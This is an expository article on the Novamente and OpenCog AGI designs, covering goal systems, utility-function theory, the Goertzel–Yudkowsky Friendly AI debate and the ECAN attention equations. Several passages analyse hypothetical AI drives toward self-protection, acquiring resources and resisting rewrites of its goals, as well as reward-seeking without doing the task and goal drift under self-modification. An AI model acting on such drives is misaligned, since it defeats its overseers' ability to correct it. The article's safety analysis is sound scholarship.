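# Goal systems and attention allocation in the Novamente and OpenCog designs

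## Novamente, OpenCog and the question of utility functions

Novamente and OpenCog were related designs for artificial general intelligence (AGI), software meant to solve many kinds of problems in many settings, including problems its programmers had not foreseen. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician by training, led both. Novamente began in 2001 as a company's private project, and in 2008 Goertzel and his colleagues publicly released much of its code as OpenCog. In both designs, the programmers supply some top-level goals, the machine works out subgoals that should help achieve them, and an internal economy divides processor time and memory among the pieces of knowledge the machine stores.

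At first sight, a design with goals at the top resembles what decision theorists call an expected-utility maximizer, a system that chooses the actions it expects to yield the most of some quantity. Much of the early writing on the dangers of advanced AI took this as its model. Goertzel doubted that real general intelligence would work that way. It is harder to tell whether his own designs support his view, partly because people mean several different things when they say that a machine "has a utility function".

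### From Webmind to OpenCog

In the 1990s Goertzel developed the psynet model, a theory in which a mind is a population of patterns that act on one another, pass attention around and give rise to new patterns. He gave his first program in this spirit, Antimagicians (1994), very few built-in structures, hoping that the structure of a mind would emerge from experience. Goertzel and Pennachin (*Artificial General Intelligence*, 2007) report that it did not emerge, and that they put much more structure into the later systems by hand.

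The next attempt was Webmind Inc., which Goertzel and a group of friends founded in 1997. At its peak, 50 scientists and engineers on four continents worked on its AI. Parts of the software were used in financial prediction and information retrieval, but the company aimed to build a program that could hold intelligent conversations, learn from experience and eventually rewrite its own source code. The company collapsed in late March 2001. The following month, Goertzel (2001) estimated in *The Webmind AI Engine* that a first version was 18 to 24 months away if new funding came.

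Members of the same team started Novamente that year, keeping the theory but replacing the software. Goertzel led it with Cassio Pennachin, Andre Senna, Pei Wang and others, according to *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023). In *Virtual Easter Egg Hunting*, Goertzel describes the long-term aim as an "artificial scientist" that would take in data from the Internet and make discoveries with human researchers. In the meantime, the company applied early versions to genetic and protein data and to text analysis for national security, and taught one version to play fetch and tag in a simulated world.

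Goertzel and Pennachin described Novamente as completely designed and partially implemented, with one or two years of programming left. That estimate was badly wrong. Five years after their book came out, Goertzel (2012) was still arguing in *CogPrime* about what the system would do once somebody had built and educated it. Most descriptions of these machines therefore describe intended behaviour, and it matters a good deal whether any particular mechanism ever ran.

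OpenCog had two layers, which are easy to confuse. The OpenCog Framework was general infrastructure, with a store for knowledge and a scheduler into which any researcher could plug an algorithm. Hart and Goertzel (2008), in *OpenCog*, presented it at the first AGI conference that March. OpenCogPrime, later shortened to CogPrime, was Goertzel's design for a mind to run on that infrastructure, and he set it out in an online book, Goertzel (2008), in *OpenCog Prime*. A researcher could use the framework and ignore Goertzel's ideas about goals. The project's wiki, OpenCog's *The Open Cognition Project*, lists two founding sponsors: Novamente LLC, which contributed staff, and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that contributed money. Google paid eleven students to work on OpenCog and a sister project in the summer of 2008. Google's *OpenCog and GSoC* (2008) gives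 the ambition as "powerful AI at the human level and beyond". From about 2020, a group of OpenCog developers rebuilt the system almost from scratch under the name Hyperon.

### Atoms and MindAgents

Novamente and OpenCog each keep all their knowledge in a single shared store, a network of nodes and links. The designers call both nodes and links Atoms, and most Atoms don't correspond to any English word. A node can stand for a concept, a perceived object, a number or a small program. A link records a relation, such as that one concept is a special case of another, that one statement implies another, or that two Atoms have tended to be useful at the same time. A link can join any number of Atoms, whereas a link in an ordinary graph joins only two nodes. It can also point to other links, so the network can hold statements about statements.

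Every Atom carries a truth value, which in its simplest form consists of a probability, which the designers call strength, and a weight of evidence. The weight of evidence indicates how firmly the system should hold the strength, which a probability alone cannot show. For example, a link might record that crows are black with a strength of 0.9. If that figure rests on ten crows, nine of them black, then by a simple count five more crows, all white, would lower it to 9 in 15, or 0.6. If it rests on ten thousand crows, the same five would leave it at almost 0.9.

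Each Atom also carries an attention value, whose two parts, short-term and long-term importance, govern its claims on processor time and on memory.

Atoms are passive, and software processes called MindAgents go through the store and change it. One MindAgent draws probabilistic inferences from the Atoms it selects, another updates importance, another blends existing concepts into new ones, and a few do housekeeping such as saving the store to disk. On each machine, the MindAgents take turns in a circular queue, each running briefly before yielding the processor to the next. They interact through the store. For example, an inference process can add a link that the process searching for promising concepts may use a moment later.

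This was the main difference from Webmind, where every node was an autonomous agent with its own behaviour. A moderately sized Webmind ran millions of these agents, while a comparable Novamente would run hundreds of MindAgents. Goertzel and Pennachin credit the change with making the system a thousand times faster and cutting memory use by a factor of a hundred, though these are their own figures for their own systems.

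Goals are kept in the same store as everything else. In Goertzel's account of Novamente, the system's current goals are a set of predicates, or conditions that may hold of the world to varying degrees. One MindAgent updates the list of active goals by estimating which are achievable with the available resources. A goal therefore has a truth value, like any other Atom. An Atom's standard numbers do not include a rating of how good it would be for the thing it describes to come true.

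### Utility functions and what the axioms guarantee

A utility function supplies exactly such a rating. It gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. An expected-utility maximizer looks at each action open to it, multiplies the utility of every outcome by the probability that the action leads there, adds up the products and takes the action with the highest total:

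EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Suppose a program controls a dog in a simulated world, and a player has thrown a ball into long grass. Bringing back the ball has utility 10, bringing back a stick has utility 4, and bringing back nothing has utility 0. If the dog searches the grass, it has a 50 per cent chance of finding the ball and otherwise returns with nothing, so the expected utility is 0.5 × 10 = 5. If it goes for a stick nearby, it has a 90 per cent chance of bringing it back, so the expected utility is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. A program that maximizes expected utility therefore searches the grass. If the stick's utility were 6, the order of preference would still be ball, stick, nothing, but the stick's expected utility would be 5.4 and the program would choose it instead. Choices under uncertainty therefore depend on how much the utilities of the outcomes differ as well as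 on their ranking.

It is fair to ask where such numbers could come from. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard answer in the 1940s. They started from an agent's preferences between gambles, where to prefer one gamble means only that the agent would choose it, and they imposed a few conditions. In the usual modern statement there are four:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
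- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and some third prize is better than the same toss between B and that prize.

They proved that for any agent whose preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, which are also what differ between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The continuity condition fixes the numbers. On a scale where the ball is worth 10 and getting nothing is worth 0, the stick is worth 4 if the agent is indifferent between getting the stick for certain and a 40 per cent chance of the ball.

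The theorem guarantees only that if an agent's preferences meet the four conditions, some utility function fits them. It does not show that a given machine meets those conditions, or that intelligent machines in general do. The agent need not store the function or compute anything with it, and the axioms do not determine which outcomes must have high utility or require the function to stay the same over time.

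### Three claims about one machine

Someone who says that an AI system has a utility function may mean that the program contains one, that some utility function describes its choices, or that such a description helps predict what it will do. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

Reading a program's code can show whether it contains a utility function. Many chess programs contain something close to one, a routine that scores positions. Webmind is a less obvious case. Goertzel gave it three basic goals to start from: making users happy, keeping memory use away from the danger level, and creating new information. A list of goals is not a utility function unless something also fixes how much user happiness is worth a given loss of new information. A single top-level goal comes closer, since the degree to which it is met could serve as the number to maximize. Novamente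 Atoms at one stage carried a quantity called "recent utility", which measured how much the system had lately gained from processing that Atom. Despite its name, it was not a utility function, because it rated pieces of knowledge rather than outcomes.

The claim that some utility function describes a system's choices is a claim about behaviour, and it is empty unless someone specifies in advance what counts as an outcome. Without that restriction, a function can assign 1 to the exact history a machine produces and 0 to every other history, which makes any machine, or even a stone, a perfect maximizer. If only the object in the dog's mouth matters, no utility function fits a program that trades a ball for a stick, the stick for a bone and the bone for the ball, preferring the new object each time. Human beings seem to fail the test too. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion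 and Machine Ethics*, cite experiments on human choice to support their view that individual people have incoherent preferences. According to Goertzel and Pennachin, an intelligent system's goals may be partly implicit and can also change over time, either through drift or because some goals encourage their own modification. If they are right, a single fixed function over outcomes would fit such a system only for a while.

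To predict a system's behaviour from its utility function, an observer has to know the function beforehand, rather than fit it to the behaviour afterwards. The function also has to be simple enough to reason with, and the system has to be competent enough for its goals to show in the results. The method can be powerful when these conditions hold. For example, anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat a beginner without being able to predict a single move. But a system can contain an explicit utility function and still not be predictable from it, if it has too little time to work out the best action or if other processes drive most of its behaviour. In Novamente, what happens in the next second depends on which MindAgent is at the head of the queue and which Atoms are important at that moment. An observer who knew its top-level goals might be able to predict a lot about a month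 of activity but almost nothing about a minute.

### Why the distinction mattered

The people who worried most about advanced AI reasoned from goal-maximizing agents, and some of them had close professional ties to Goertzel. Eliezer Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, the non-profit that helped found OpenCog. His *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) was a chapter for the volume that Goertzel and Pennachin were then editing. Goertzel held the title of Director of Research at the institute in 2008, although, according to the discussion site Alignment Forum, he disagreed with the institute's arguments about the need for Friendly AI.

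"Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI that aims to benefit humans. The thesis is that a self-improving machine could become too powerful for anyone to stop, so its makers must give it the right goals before that happens. Muehlhauser and Helm, writing for the institute after it was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrate the danger with a machine built to maximize the number of paperclips. Great skill at reaching goals gives no reason to expect that the machine will ever decide it has made enough, or that moral argument will move it. They explicitly set aside the reinforcement-learning agents of their day, which maximize a reward signal, and assume a future design with a utility function over states of the world.

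The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an advanced system will very likely have certain "basic AI drives", and that its particular goal hardly matters. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) lists these as drives to be rational, to protect itself, to acquire resources, to preserve its utility function and to avoid "counterfeit utility", which means raising the score without achieving the outcome. The reasoning is that a machine can achieve almost any goal more easily if it still exists and has more resources. Similarly, it will seek to preserve its utility function because changing it would make the current goal harder to achieve. For example, a machine that rates futures by how many balls it fetches will give a low rating to being rewritten to fetch sticks, because it would then fetch fewer balls.

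These drives depend on the maximizer model to different degrees. Self-protection and the pursuit of resources seem to need only a system that plans competently for some lasting goal, whatever form the goal takes in the code. The argument that a system will preserve its utility function also assumes that the system has something definite to preserve, judges proposed changes by it, and has enough control over its own development to act on that judgment. Denying that a machine has an explicit utility function therefore answers only part of Omohundro's argument.

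Several builders of general AI denied that the expected-utility model would fit advanced AI. Goertzel came to hold that goals arise within a self-organizing system that maximizes them only approximately and may later drop them. But part of his objection to the Friendly AI programme was separate from this view. He and Pitt, whose work on OpenCog the Singularity Institute had funded, held that nobody could guarantee friendliness. A proof would need major advances in mathematics, a formal definition of friendliness, and probably a formal model of the physical world. It would still need these even if every advanced AI were a perfect expected-utility maximizer.

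Pei Wang, who had been Webmind's director of research, addressed goals more directly in his chapter of Goertzel and Pennachin's volume, though he was not replying to Yudkowsky or Omohundro. His reasoning system NARS derives new tasks from old ones under constant shortages of knowledge and time, and the derived tasks can become "alienated" from the original ones. The system then pursues goals that neither its designer nor its environment directly assigned, so its original goals would be a weak guide to its behaviour. This is a reason not to predict its behaviour as that of a maximizer, but it offers little reassurance about safety. Wang accepted that the system would sometimes be "out of control", and he thought its creativity came from the same source.

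## How the first Novamente design acquired its goals, 2001 to 2007

Like Wang, Goertzel expected a learning system's goals to shift, and he expected bigger shifts once the system could rewrite its own code. In an essay on AI morality, Goertzel (2002) therefore asked which values were likely to survive in such a system, as well as how its builders could give it the values they wanted. He thought general, abstract values were the most likely to survive. He argued that programmers should build those in and teachers should add the more specific ones.

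### Abstract values at the top

Some of the values Goertzel proposed concern patterns, by which he meant regularities of almost any kind. A good machine would create new patterns, keep a diverse stock of them and preserve old ones that had proved valuable. It would also keep itself healthy, preserve life, make other living and intelligent beings happy, and value human happiness and existence. Goertzel doubted that an advanced machine needed self-preservation as a basic value. But experiments with early prototypes had convinced him that a young system needed something like it, because it had to treat running out of memory as bad without first working out why that would be bad for anyone else.

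He called some of these values Easy and others Hard, according to how easily he thought programmers could build them in. The values about patterns and health were Easy, since a program can measure how many new patterns it has found or how much memory it has left. Life and happiness were Hard because a new system has no concept of either, and by the time it has formed one, its mind may be too complex for anyone to edit safely.

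Goertzel also distinguished basic values from the derived values that apply them to particular cases. Nearly everyone values human life, for example, but people who share that value disagree fiercely about abortion and capital punishment. A value that is basic for one kind of mind may be derived for another. A machine that valued life in general might treat the value of human life as one application among many, much as people treat the value of cows. Goertzel arranged basic and derived values in a "value dual network". It is partly a hierarchy, in which more abstract values are higher up and have more control over the others, and partly a web, because a basic value draws some of its strength from the derived values below it.

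Goertzel conjectured that complex systems tend to settle into this form. If so, a self-modifying machine would eventually rearrange its values to put the abstract ones on top, and its builders would do better to arrange them that way from the start. He admitted that the dual network was only a hypothesis about minds, supported by intuition and scattered evidence from several disciplines.

Goertzel's own list of values kept changing. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004), he started with happiness alone as a standard for judging the long-term future. He then added growth, meaning more numerous and more complex patterns, to rule out a universe frozen in a single state of bliss. He added choice because a universe devoted only to happiness and growth would probably have no place for human beings. He wrote that nobody can always maximize happiness and growth at once, so in practice one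 has to maximize a weighted average of them. This average has the form of a utility function, although he was describing an ethical standard, not code. In *The Hidden Pattern* (2006), he named his personal values as freedom, joy and growth.

### The dispute over a single top-level goal

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI*, had proposed a very different arrangement, in which the machine had a single top-level goal, Friendliness, and everything else was a subgoal. The machine would improve itself, for instance, only because it predicted that this would make it more Friendly. *Creating Friendly AI* calls such a goal system "cleanly causal" because it contains only top-level goals, decisions and beliefs. A subgoal is only a belief that one event will lead to another. If such a machine came to believe that it would do more good switched off, it would have no separate reason to keep running.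 Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: ethics is knowable*, added that one can always describe an ideal goal system without mentioning subgoals, as a series of decisions that depend only on their predicted long-run results. This is close to the expected-utility maximizer of decision theory.

Yudkowsky wanted the hierarchy so that the machine would stay Friendly when it rewrote itself. As in Omohundro's later argument about utility functions, a machine whose chief goal is Friendliness should reject changes it expects to make it less Friendly. If it had several independent goals, it might accept a change that helped one of them at the expense of Friendliness. He didn't think programmers could write Friendliness down as a set of rules. People would have to teach it to the machine, which they would keep off the Internet until it had learned enough.

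While he was still Webmind's chief technology officer, Goertzel had called *Creating Friendly AI* the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in years. *Novamente goal system* (Goertzel 2002) explained how to approximate the scheme it proposed in Novamente, which had no built-in hierarchy of goals. Programmers would constantly feed activation to a node called MaximizeFriendliness and encourage the system to represent its other goals as special cases of that one. The same software could therefore have a single dominant goal or several competing ones, depending on its parameters.

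Goertzel had two objections, however. One followed from the dual network. Being good to humans is a fairly concrete value, and he thought it an unnatural one for a radically nonhuman mind. If it sat above more abstract values, he thought, the machine would almost certainly overturn that arrangement as it modified itself.

In reply, Yudkowsky (2002) argued in *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality* that Goertzel had confused the order of categories, which runs from general to specific, with the order of goals and subgoals, which runs from ends to means. For example, "animal" is a more general category than "dog", but nobody feeds a dog as a means of feeding animals. According to Yudkowsky, goals mostly concern mid-level categories, which people can easily picture and know how to handle. This seems to answer the objection, because even if minds do organize their concepts with the abstract ones on top,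 their ultimate ends need not be abstract.

Goertzel's other objection is harder to answer. If a machine makes a small mistake while rewriting itself and becomes slightly worse at judging what is Friendly, it will judge its next rewrite by the damaged standard, and such errors could accumulate. Programmers might not be able to prevent this by adding a goal never to change the concept of Friendliness, because the meaning of a node in Novamente depends on its links to a huge number of other nodes. A major rewrite would alter many of them, so the Friendliness node could mean something else even if it looked exactly the same.

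Goertzel compared the stability of goal systems to the weather, which intuition predicts badly. In *Re: supergoal stability*, Yudkowsky (2002) objected that a mind choosing how to improve itself is not drifting at random. That is true, but the errors Goertzel described don't have to be random, because a machine that checks for errors with a faulty standard can miss them anyway. Goertzel's own abstract values would be open to the same process, though he guessed that they would drift less. Neither man had a system to test this on, and Goertzel thought that serious study would have to wait for AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees.

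Goertzel and Yudkowsky did agree that people should keep correcting the machine. Goertzel noted that people who often talk to one another tend to keep the same definitions of concepts, and he suspected that Novamente would keep a human notion of Friendliness only if it lived among friendly humans. Yudkowsky thought that even highly abstract goals could be stable if they had known connections to concrete concepts and experience could still correct them, perhaps through something as simple as a programmer pressing a yes/no button.

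### Building goals from reward

In the 2002 design, such corrections would reach the machine through a PleasureNode, a rough equivalent of the chemical and electrical signals that produce pleasure in a brain. The system's simplest goal was to increase this node's satisfaction. Goertzel had wired the node to respond to the Easy values about patterns, so its satisfaction rose when, for example, the system created new patterns. Because some activities bring more pleasure later than immediately, the system would have to learn many subgoals with no obvious connection to pleasure.

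Programmers could not directly code Hard values such as pleasure at human happiness, because the machine could not yet recognize a happy person. They could wait until it had formed a concept of human happiness and then connect that concept to the PleasureNode by hand. But Novamente would spread the concept over many nodes and links, so they would have trouble finding it and might change it by interfering. Goertzel also expected the machine to undo the connection later. He preferred to let teachers raise the machine's pleasure directly. If they did this repeatedly around living things and happy people, the machine would learn to value them. It would first need better senses, which he put off for at least two years.

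By 2006 Goertzel was describing goals as predicates, or conditions, which makes it clearer how reward could build them up. One condition can become a subgoal of another when a link in the shared store indicates that the first tends to bring about the second. In *Virtual Easter Egg Hunting*, Goertzel gives the example of playing fetch as a subgoal of getting a reward. The system may then learn that getting the ball and delivering it together amount to playing fetch, and both become subgoals too. It learns these connections with the same inference methods it uses for any other fact about the world.

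Rewarding a machine for fetching a ball could affect it in several ways. The reward may be the machine's goal, in which case it has just as much reason to take the reward without fetching, if it can. The reward may instead be evidence about a goal, where the machine is trying to do what its teacher wants and learns from the reward that fetching was right. Pressing its own reward button would then be pointless, because it would learn nothing about the teacher's wishes. Or the reward may strengthen a procedure, making the machine more likely to repeat what it just did. This can work in a program that stores no goals and makes no predictions about reward.

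The PleasureNode and the goal of getting a reward both make reward what the machine seeks, whereas Yudkowsky's yes/no button was meant as evidence about what the goal should be. *Creating Friendly AI* calls a design "external reference semantics" if the machine treats its current top-level goal as a correctable description of something outside itself. Such a design becomes necessary once the machine can resist changes to its goals, because it might otherwise protect a mistaken one. Novamente was also meant to strengthen useful procedures directly, by giving importance to Atoms that its MindAgents often used.

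These differences matter most for the Hard values. A machine that has repeatedly felt pleasure around happy people has learned to expect pleasure when people are happy. In Yudkowsky's terms, human happiness is only a subgoal for that machine, which would lose interest in it if it found an easier source of pleasure. Goertzel hoped that the web-like part of the dual network would give learned values some strength of their own, but he did not describe how a learned means would become an end. He gave the Hard values only "a prayer of survival" once the machine had rewritten itself many times.

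### The control loop

The 2006 design begins with a pool of top-level goals, and the programmers give each a different amount of importance. A MindAgent called FeasibilityUpdating keeps the list of active goals, which it selects from the top-level goals and their subgoals.

To estimate how feasible a goal is, the system attaches a set of entries to it. Each entry has the form (t, p, E), where t is the truth value of the claim that the system can achieve the goal to degree p with effort E. For a goal of collecting eggs, one entry might give a 0.3 chance of finding half of them with little effort, and another might give a 0.7 chance with a lot of effort. If the system has already tried a procedure for the goal, it can estimate the effort from what happened. It can also estimate feasibility without a plan. If most goals of a certain kind have been achievable with a certain amount of effort,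 a new goal of that kind probably is too.

Another MindAgent then chooses goals by combining their feasibility with the importance they stand to receive from other goals. For each chosen goal, it looks for a procedure with a good chance of success relative to the effort required. It also checks the procedures already waiting to run, because one of them may achieve the new goal without extra effort. Goertzel described this as an optimization problem, getting as much important work done as possible with limited resources, but he planned to start with simple rules of thumb and left the exact formulas open. Choosing a procedure resembles the expected-utility calculation for the dog and the ball, with effort counted against each option, but the system would work from a changing list of goals instead of scoring whole outcomes.

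The chosen procedure enters a pool of active procedures. It runs one module at a time when its input conditions are met, and the system charges the processor time to the procedure's goal. If an important goal has no workable procedure, the system tries to make one. It can convert what it already knows about achieving the goal into a program, or use MOSES, which evolves programs by repeatedly varying the ones that score well.

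The system can also add new goals to the loop. In goal refinement, it starts from an existing goal and searches for conditions that would imply that goal. Blending is a cruder method, in which the system attaches some links from one goal and some from another to a new Atom. For example, it might blend "find an egg" and "hide behind the couch" into "hide an egg behind the couch". Because a blended goal need not be a means to any earlier one, blending could make Novamente's goal system very different from Yudkowsky's cleanly causal hierarchy. But promises of importance ultimately come only from the top-level goals, so a blend that the system could not connect to one of them would have little chance of selection.

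### An egg hunt, from goal to action

Goertzel illustrated the design with a children's game in which players take turns hiding eggs for the others to find. In his example, Novamente controls one of the seekers and has two goals, to find as many eggs as possible and to find more eggs than anybody else. It sees an egg under a couch across the room, which no one else seems to be going after. It also sees two eggs on a shelf, but another player may be heading for one of them.

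The goal of finding as many eggs as possible leads to a procedure for fetching the two eggs from the shelf, and the goal of beating everybody leads to one for fetching the egg under the couch. The system can put both procedures in the active pool and give each an importance that reflects its goal, or look for a single procedure that serves either goal.

The goal of beating everybody is awkward to pursue because the system would have to keep counting every player's eggs. If Bill and Bob are usually the fastest seekers, the system may learn that finding more eggs than both of them probably means beating everybody, and it gives this link a strength of 0.9. FeasibilityUpdating finds the link and, after a little inference, records estimates that beating Bill and beating Bob would each take less effort than the original goal. Another MindAgent then passes promises of importance to these two new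 subgoals, which gives each a good chance of getting its own procedure.

Pursuing a subgoal as a shortcut to the original goal makes the task easier but changes what the system is trying to do. If the subgoal is to beat Bill and Bob, the system can achieve it and still lose to a third child who has a lucky day. The system can withdraw the original goal's promises to a subgoal at any time, so it can drop one that has stopped helping. But it must first detect that the link between the subgoal and the original goal has become unreliable, which takes some of the attention that the shortcut was supposed to save.

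Meanwhile, the system is learning how to find eggs. It records, for example, that a player about a metre tall easily found an egg under a couch. From many such records, it may discover that short players are better than tall ones at finding eggs under couches, and then infer that they are better at finding eggs in low places generally. It may generalize further that players tend to find eggs they can easily see. The concept of seeing then becomes more important, and MOSES begins to search the system's memories for patterns involving it. On several occasions, an egg came into view after somebody moved an object in front of it. The system concludes that moving an object may reveal a hidden egg. It converts this belief into a procedure, and the simulated body starts moving objects to look behind them.

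### What ran in the simulated world

Novamente had never played this game. Goertzel conceded that a sceptic might regard his account as "highly technical science fiction", but he thought such exercises were necessary because designers had to plan how a whole mind would behave before building its parts.

A partial version was running in AGISim, a simulated world like a video game. It had the shared store, MindAgents and a scheduler, all on one machine, as well as simple perception and a component for executing procedures. It also had probabilistic inference, with what Goertzel called relatively crude control, and MOSES, but he had not yet fully integrated the two. Its teachers were teaching it to play fetch and tag, find objects and link words to objects. They also used the A-not-B task, which the psychologist Jean Piaget devised for infants. An adult hides a toy several times in one place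 and then, while the infant watches, hides it in another. Young infants often keep reaching for the first place.

Goertzel reported that the system could carry out fetch, tag, word-object association and the A-not-B task "in various cases". He expected it to become robust at similar tasks, but gave no success rates or comparison with simpler programs. In a separate experiment, MOSES learned from the simulated world that things near the same object tend to be near each other. A language program then translated English sentences about which countries were near each other into Atoms. The inference system combined the learned rule with these Atoms and concluded that Korea is slightly near Pakistan.

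These results support the claim that the parts could learn simple things in a simulated world, but they are much weaker evidence about the goal system, because the economic mechanisms for allocating attention and choosing actions existed only as an incomplete prototype. Goertzel named economic attention allocation as the most critical addition needed to get beyond the level of an infant. Outsiders could not easily check the rest of the design because he was withholding its technical details. He did so mainly because, if Novamente could lead to human-level intelligence, someone might use a published design to build a dangerous machine.

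## Attention allocated by an internal economy, 2006 to 2009

OpenCog's developers built the economy that Novamente lacked. In July 2008, Goertzel told developers on the project's mailing list that he and Pitt were still working out its quirks and would write a paper once it worked well. That paper, *Economic Attention Networks* by Ikle’, Pitt and colleagues, appeared in June 2009 and set out the equations. An economic attention network (ECAN) is a set of rules by which Atoms gain, lose and pass on importance. The rules influence what the machine thinks about and forgets, so they are also the main way its goals could direct its thinking.

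### Why time and memory need allocating

The AI theorist Marcus Hutter showed in 2004 that if intelligence means achieving complex computable goals, very simple programs can be as intelligent as one likes, given enormous computing resources. Ikle’ and colleagues concluded that coping with limited time and memory is the central problem of AGI. Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller (2014), in *Attention Allocation*, likewise call resource constraint the critical factor shaping general intelligence in the real world.

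The problem is easiest to see in reasoning. If a system can draw 100 inferences at each step, there are ten billion possible chains of five steps, and almost none reach a useful conclusion. Linas Vepstas, another OpenCog developer, suggested on the mailing list that the purpose of attention allocation was to cut off unpromising chains and keep the system on topic. Pitt thought this was a pretty good summary, but added that attention allocation should also guide what the system forgets and where it stores the rest.

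An Atom's attention value has two parts. Its short-term importance (STI) indicates how urgently the system should process it, and its long-term importance (LTI) indicates how much the system gains by keeping it in memory. The two are separate because an Atom can be worth keeping even if it rarely needs processing. For example, a machine should remember the way out of a burning building for years, although it will almost never need to think about it. The position of a moving ball, however, may need a lot of processing now and be useless a minute later.

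### Two currencies that nobody can exchange

STI and LTI are separate currencies that cannot be converted into each other. Goertzel wanted to prevent an Atom from buying attention now merely because it was worth remembering. He had also considered a single currency for attention, with a "credit rating" that would determine what stayed in memory. He found this workable and rather elegant, but not worth the added complexity.

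The two kinds of importance still affect each other indirectly. MindAgents tend to choose Atoms with high STI, and an Atom earns LTI when a MindAgent uses it. Conversely, an Atom whose LTI falls too low may disappear from memory, after which it can't earn either kind of importance.

ECAN resembles a Hopfield network, a simpler model in which activity spreads between connected units and a whole stored pattern can be recovered from part of it. But a Hopfield network does not conserve activation, so one unit can become active without any other becoming less so. ECAN conserves both of its currencies, so when one Atom gains STI, either other Atoms or a central fund must lose the same amount. An Atom's STI is therefore a share of a limited budget, much as its processing takes a share of limited processor time. Ikle’ and colleagues decided against calling ECAN an "economic neural network" because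 they did not offer it as a model of the brain.

The controlling software can change the total money supply by deliberately creating or removing money. In 2006, Goertzel planned to start with a fixed supply and perhaps find out later whether slight inflation made the system more intelligent.

An Atom's STI can also become negative. MindAgents that select Atoms by STI will then ignore the Atom, but it can recover if related Atoms pass it some of their STI. Goertzel's 2006 rules charged no STI rent to Atoms at or below a threshold, because Atoms with very negative STI would take a long time to become important again, making the system slow to respond to anything new. The rules treated Atoms above the threshold differently, and these Atoms made up the attentional focus. The focus works as a short-term memory, but its Atoms stay in the same store as all the others.

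### Less of a market than the name suggests

Others had proposed economies inside computers long before. In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) called their version an agoric system, after the Greek word for a marketplace. The owners of storage space and processor time would charge programs for using them. Each program would pass its costs on to those it served, until the final user paid the whole bill. A program might then give up memory when another program would pay more for it than it was worth to the first program's customers.

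The argument for this was mainly about information. An operating system with fixed rules cannot determine how useful a particular task is at a particular moment, but the programs involved may have some of that information. If they trade, prices can summarize that information without a central planner having to collect it. Miller and Drexler thought this would become more valuable as computers became more varied and harder to plan for. They also expected computational markets to contain areas of central direction, just as firms in an ordinary economy direct their employees without negotiating over every task.

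Goertzel credited Eric Baum with showing the general advantages of allocating attention by currency, although he didn't use Baum's detailed methods. His own economy had rents and wages but hardly any bargaining. He insisted that every Atom receive the same wage for being used, because if Atoms could set their own wages and MindAgents had to pay them, a MindAgent might choose a worse Atom to save money and so reason less well. He acknowledged that none of the system's economic agents yet acted with any real flexibility or intelligence.

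In an agoric system, the price of memory would come from many local trades, whereas an ECAN applies the same formula to every Atom and so loses most of the information that prices would carry in Miller and Drexler's scheme. But Miller and Drexler recognized that negotiation would be worth the overhead only for fairly large pieces of software. For medium-sized ones, accounting alone might still help to guide planning, while for the smallest even accounting would take more computation than it was worth. An Atom is far too simple to negotiate, and by this reasoning it might be too small even to keep accounts for. ECAN's fixed formulas avoid the overhead of bargaining but not that of accounting, and arguments for the efficiency of markets offer them little support.

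### How Atoms earn wages and pay rent

Ikle’ and colleagues give two versions of the equations, Variant 1 and Variant 2. In both, the CogServer, the program that runs OpenCog's MindAgents, acts as a central bank. When a MindAgent outside the ECAN identifies an Atom as valuable, it sends the Atom some "stimulus". The bank converts the stimulus into wages, which raise the Atom's STI and LTI. Atoms are passive, so another MindAgent, ImportanceUpdating, later subtracts rent from their balances and returns it to the bank.

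In Variant 1, this part of the cycle changes each Atom's STI, written s, as follows:

s = s − rent + wages

The rent depends on how the Atom's STI compares with the highest STI that any Atom has recently held:

rent = Rent × max(0, log(20 × s / recentMaxSTI) / 2), if s is above 0

rent = 0, if s is 0 or below

The capitalized Rent in the formula is an adjustable parameter. Because of the 20, an Atom is charged no rent if its STI is at most a twentieth of the recent maximum.

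Suppose the recent maximum is 100, the rent parameter is 10 and the logarithm is natural. The rent for a "ball" Atom with an STI of 100 is 10 × ln(20) / 2, or about 15.0. For a "throw" Atom with an STI of 50, it is 10 × ln(10) / 2, or about 11.5. A "cat" Atom with an STI of 4 is charged no rent, because 20 × 4 / 100 is less than 1, so its logarithm is negative.

More important Atoms therefore lose more STI to rent, but a smaller share of their total. The ball Atom loses 15 per cent of its STI, and the throw Atom loses 23 per cent. Above the exemption, doubling an Atom's STI adds only about 3.5 to its rent. A very important Atom can therefore stay in the focus for quite a while without being useful, unless something else takes its STI away.

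Ikle’ and colleagues wrote the wage formula for tests in which the network has to recover a stored pattern from a partial or noisy copy, called the cue. The formula divides a sum, Wage × Stimulus, equally among the Atoms in the cue and, as printed, divides another sum of the same size equally among all the other Atoms. If the sum is 200 and a network of 1,000 Atoms has 20 in the cue, each of those 20 receives 10, and each of the other 980 receives about 0.2. An Atom in the cue receives more than one outside it only if the cue contains fewer than half of the Atoms, though Ikle’ and colleagues expected OpenCog's memories to be much smaller than that.

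They also describe wages as positively correlated with STI. The formula doesn't include an Atom's STI, so any such correlation has to come from MindAgents using important Atoms more often. This can be self-reinforcing, since an Atom that is already important has more chances to earn wages. Rent is one of the things that limit this effect.

If the ball and throw Atoms are in the cue, they end this stage with 95.0 and 48.5. The cat Atom has 4.2.

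### How importance spreads along links

A thought about a ball should make related knowledge easier to reach, even if no MindAgent has just used that knowledge. ECAN does this through Hebbian links, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that brain cells active at the same time become more strongly connected. The weight of a Hebbian link from A to B represents the probability that B is in the attentional focus if A is. An inverse Hebbian link represents the probability that B is outside the focus if A is inside it.

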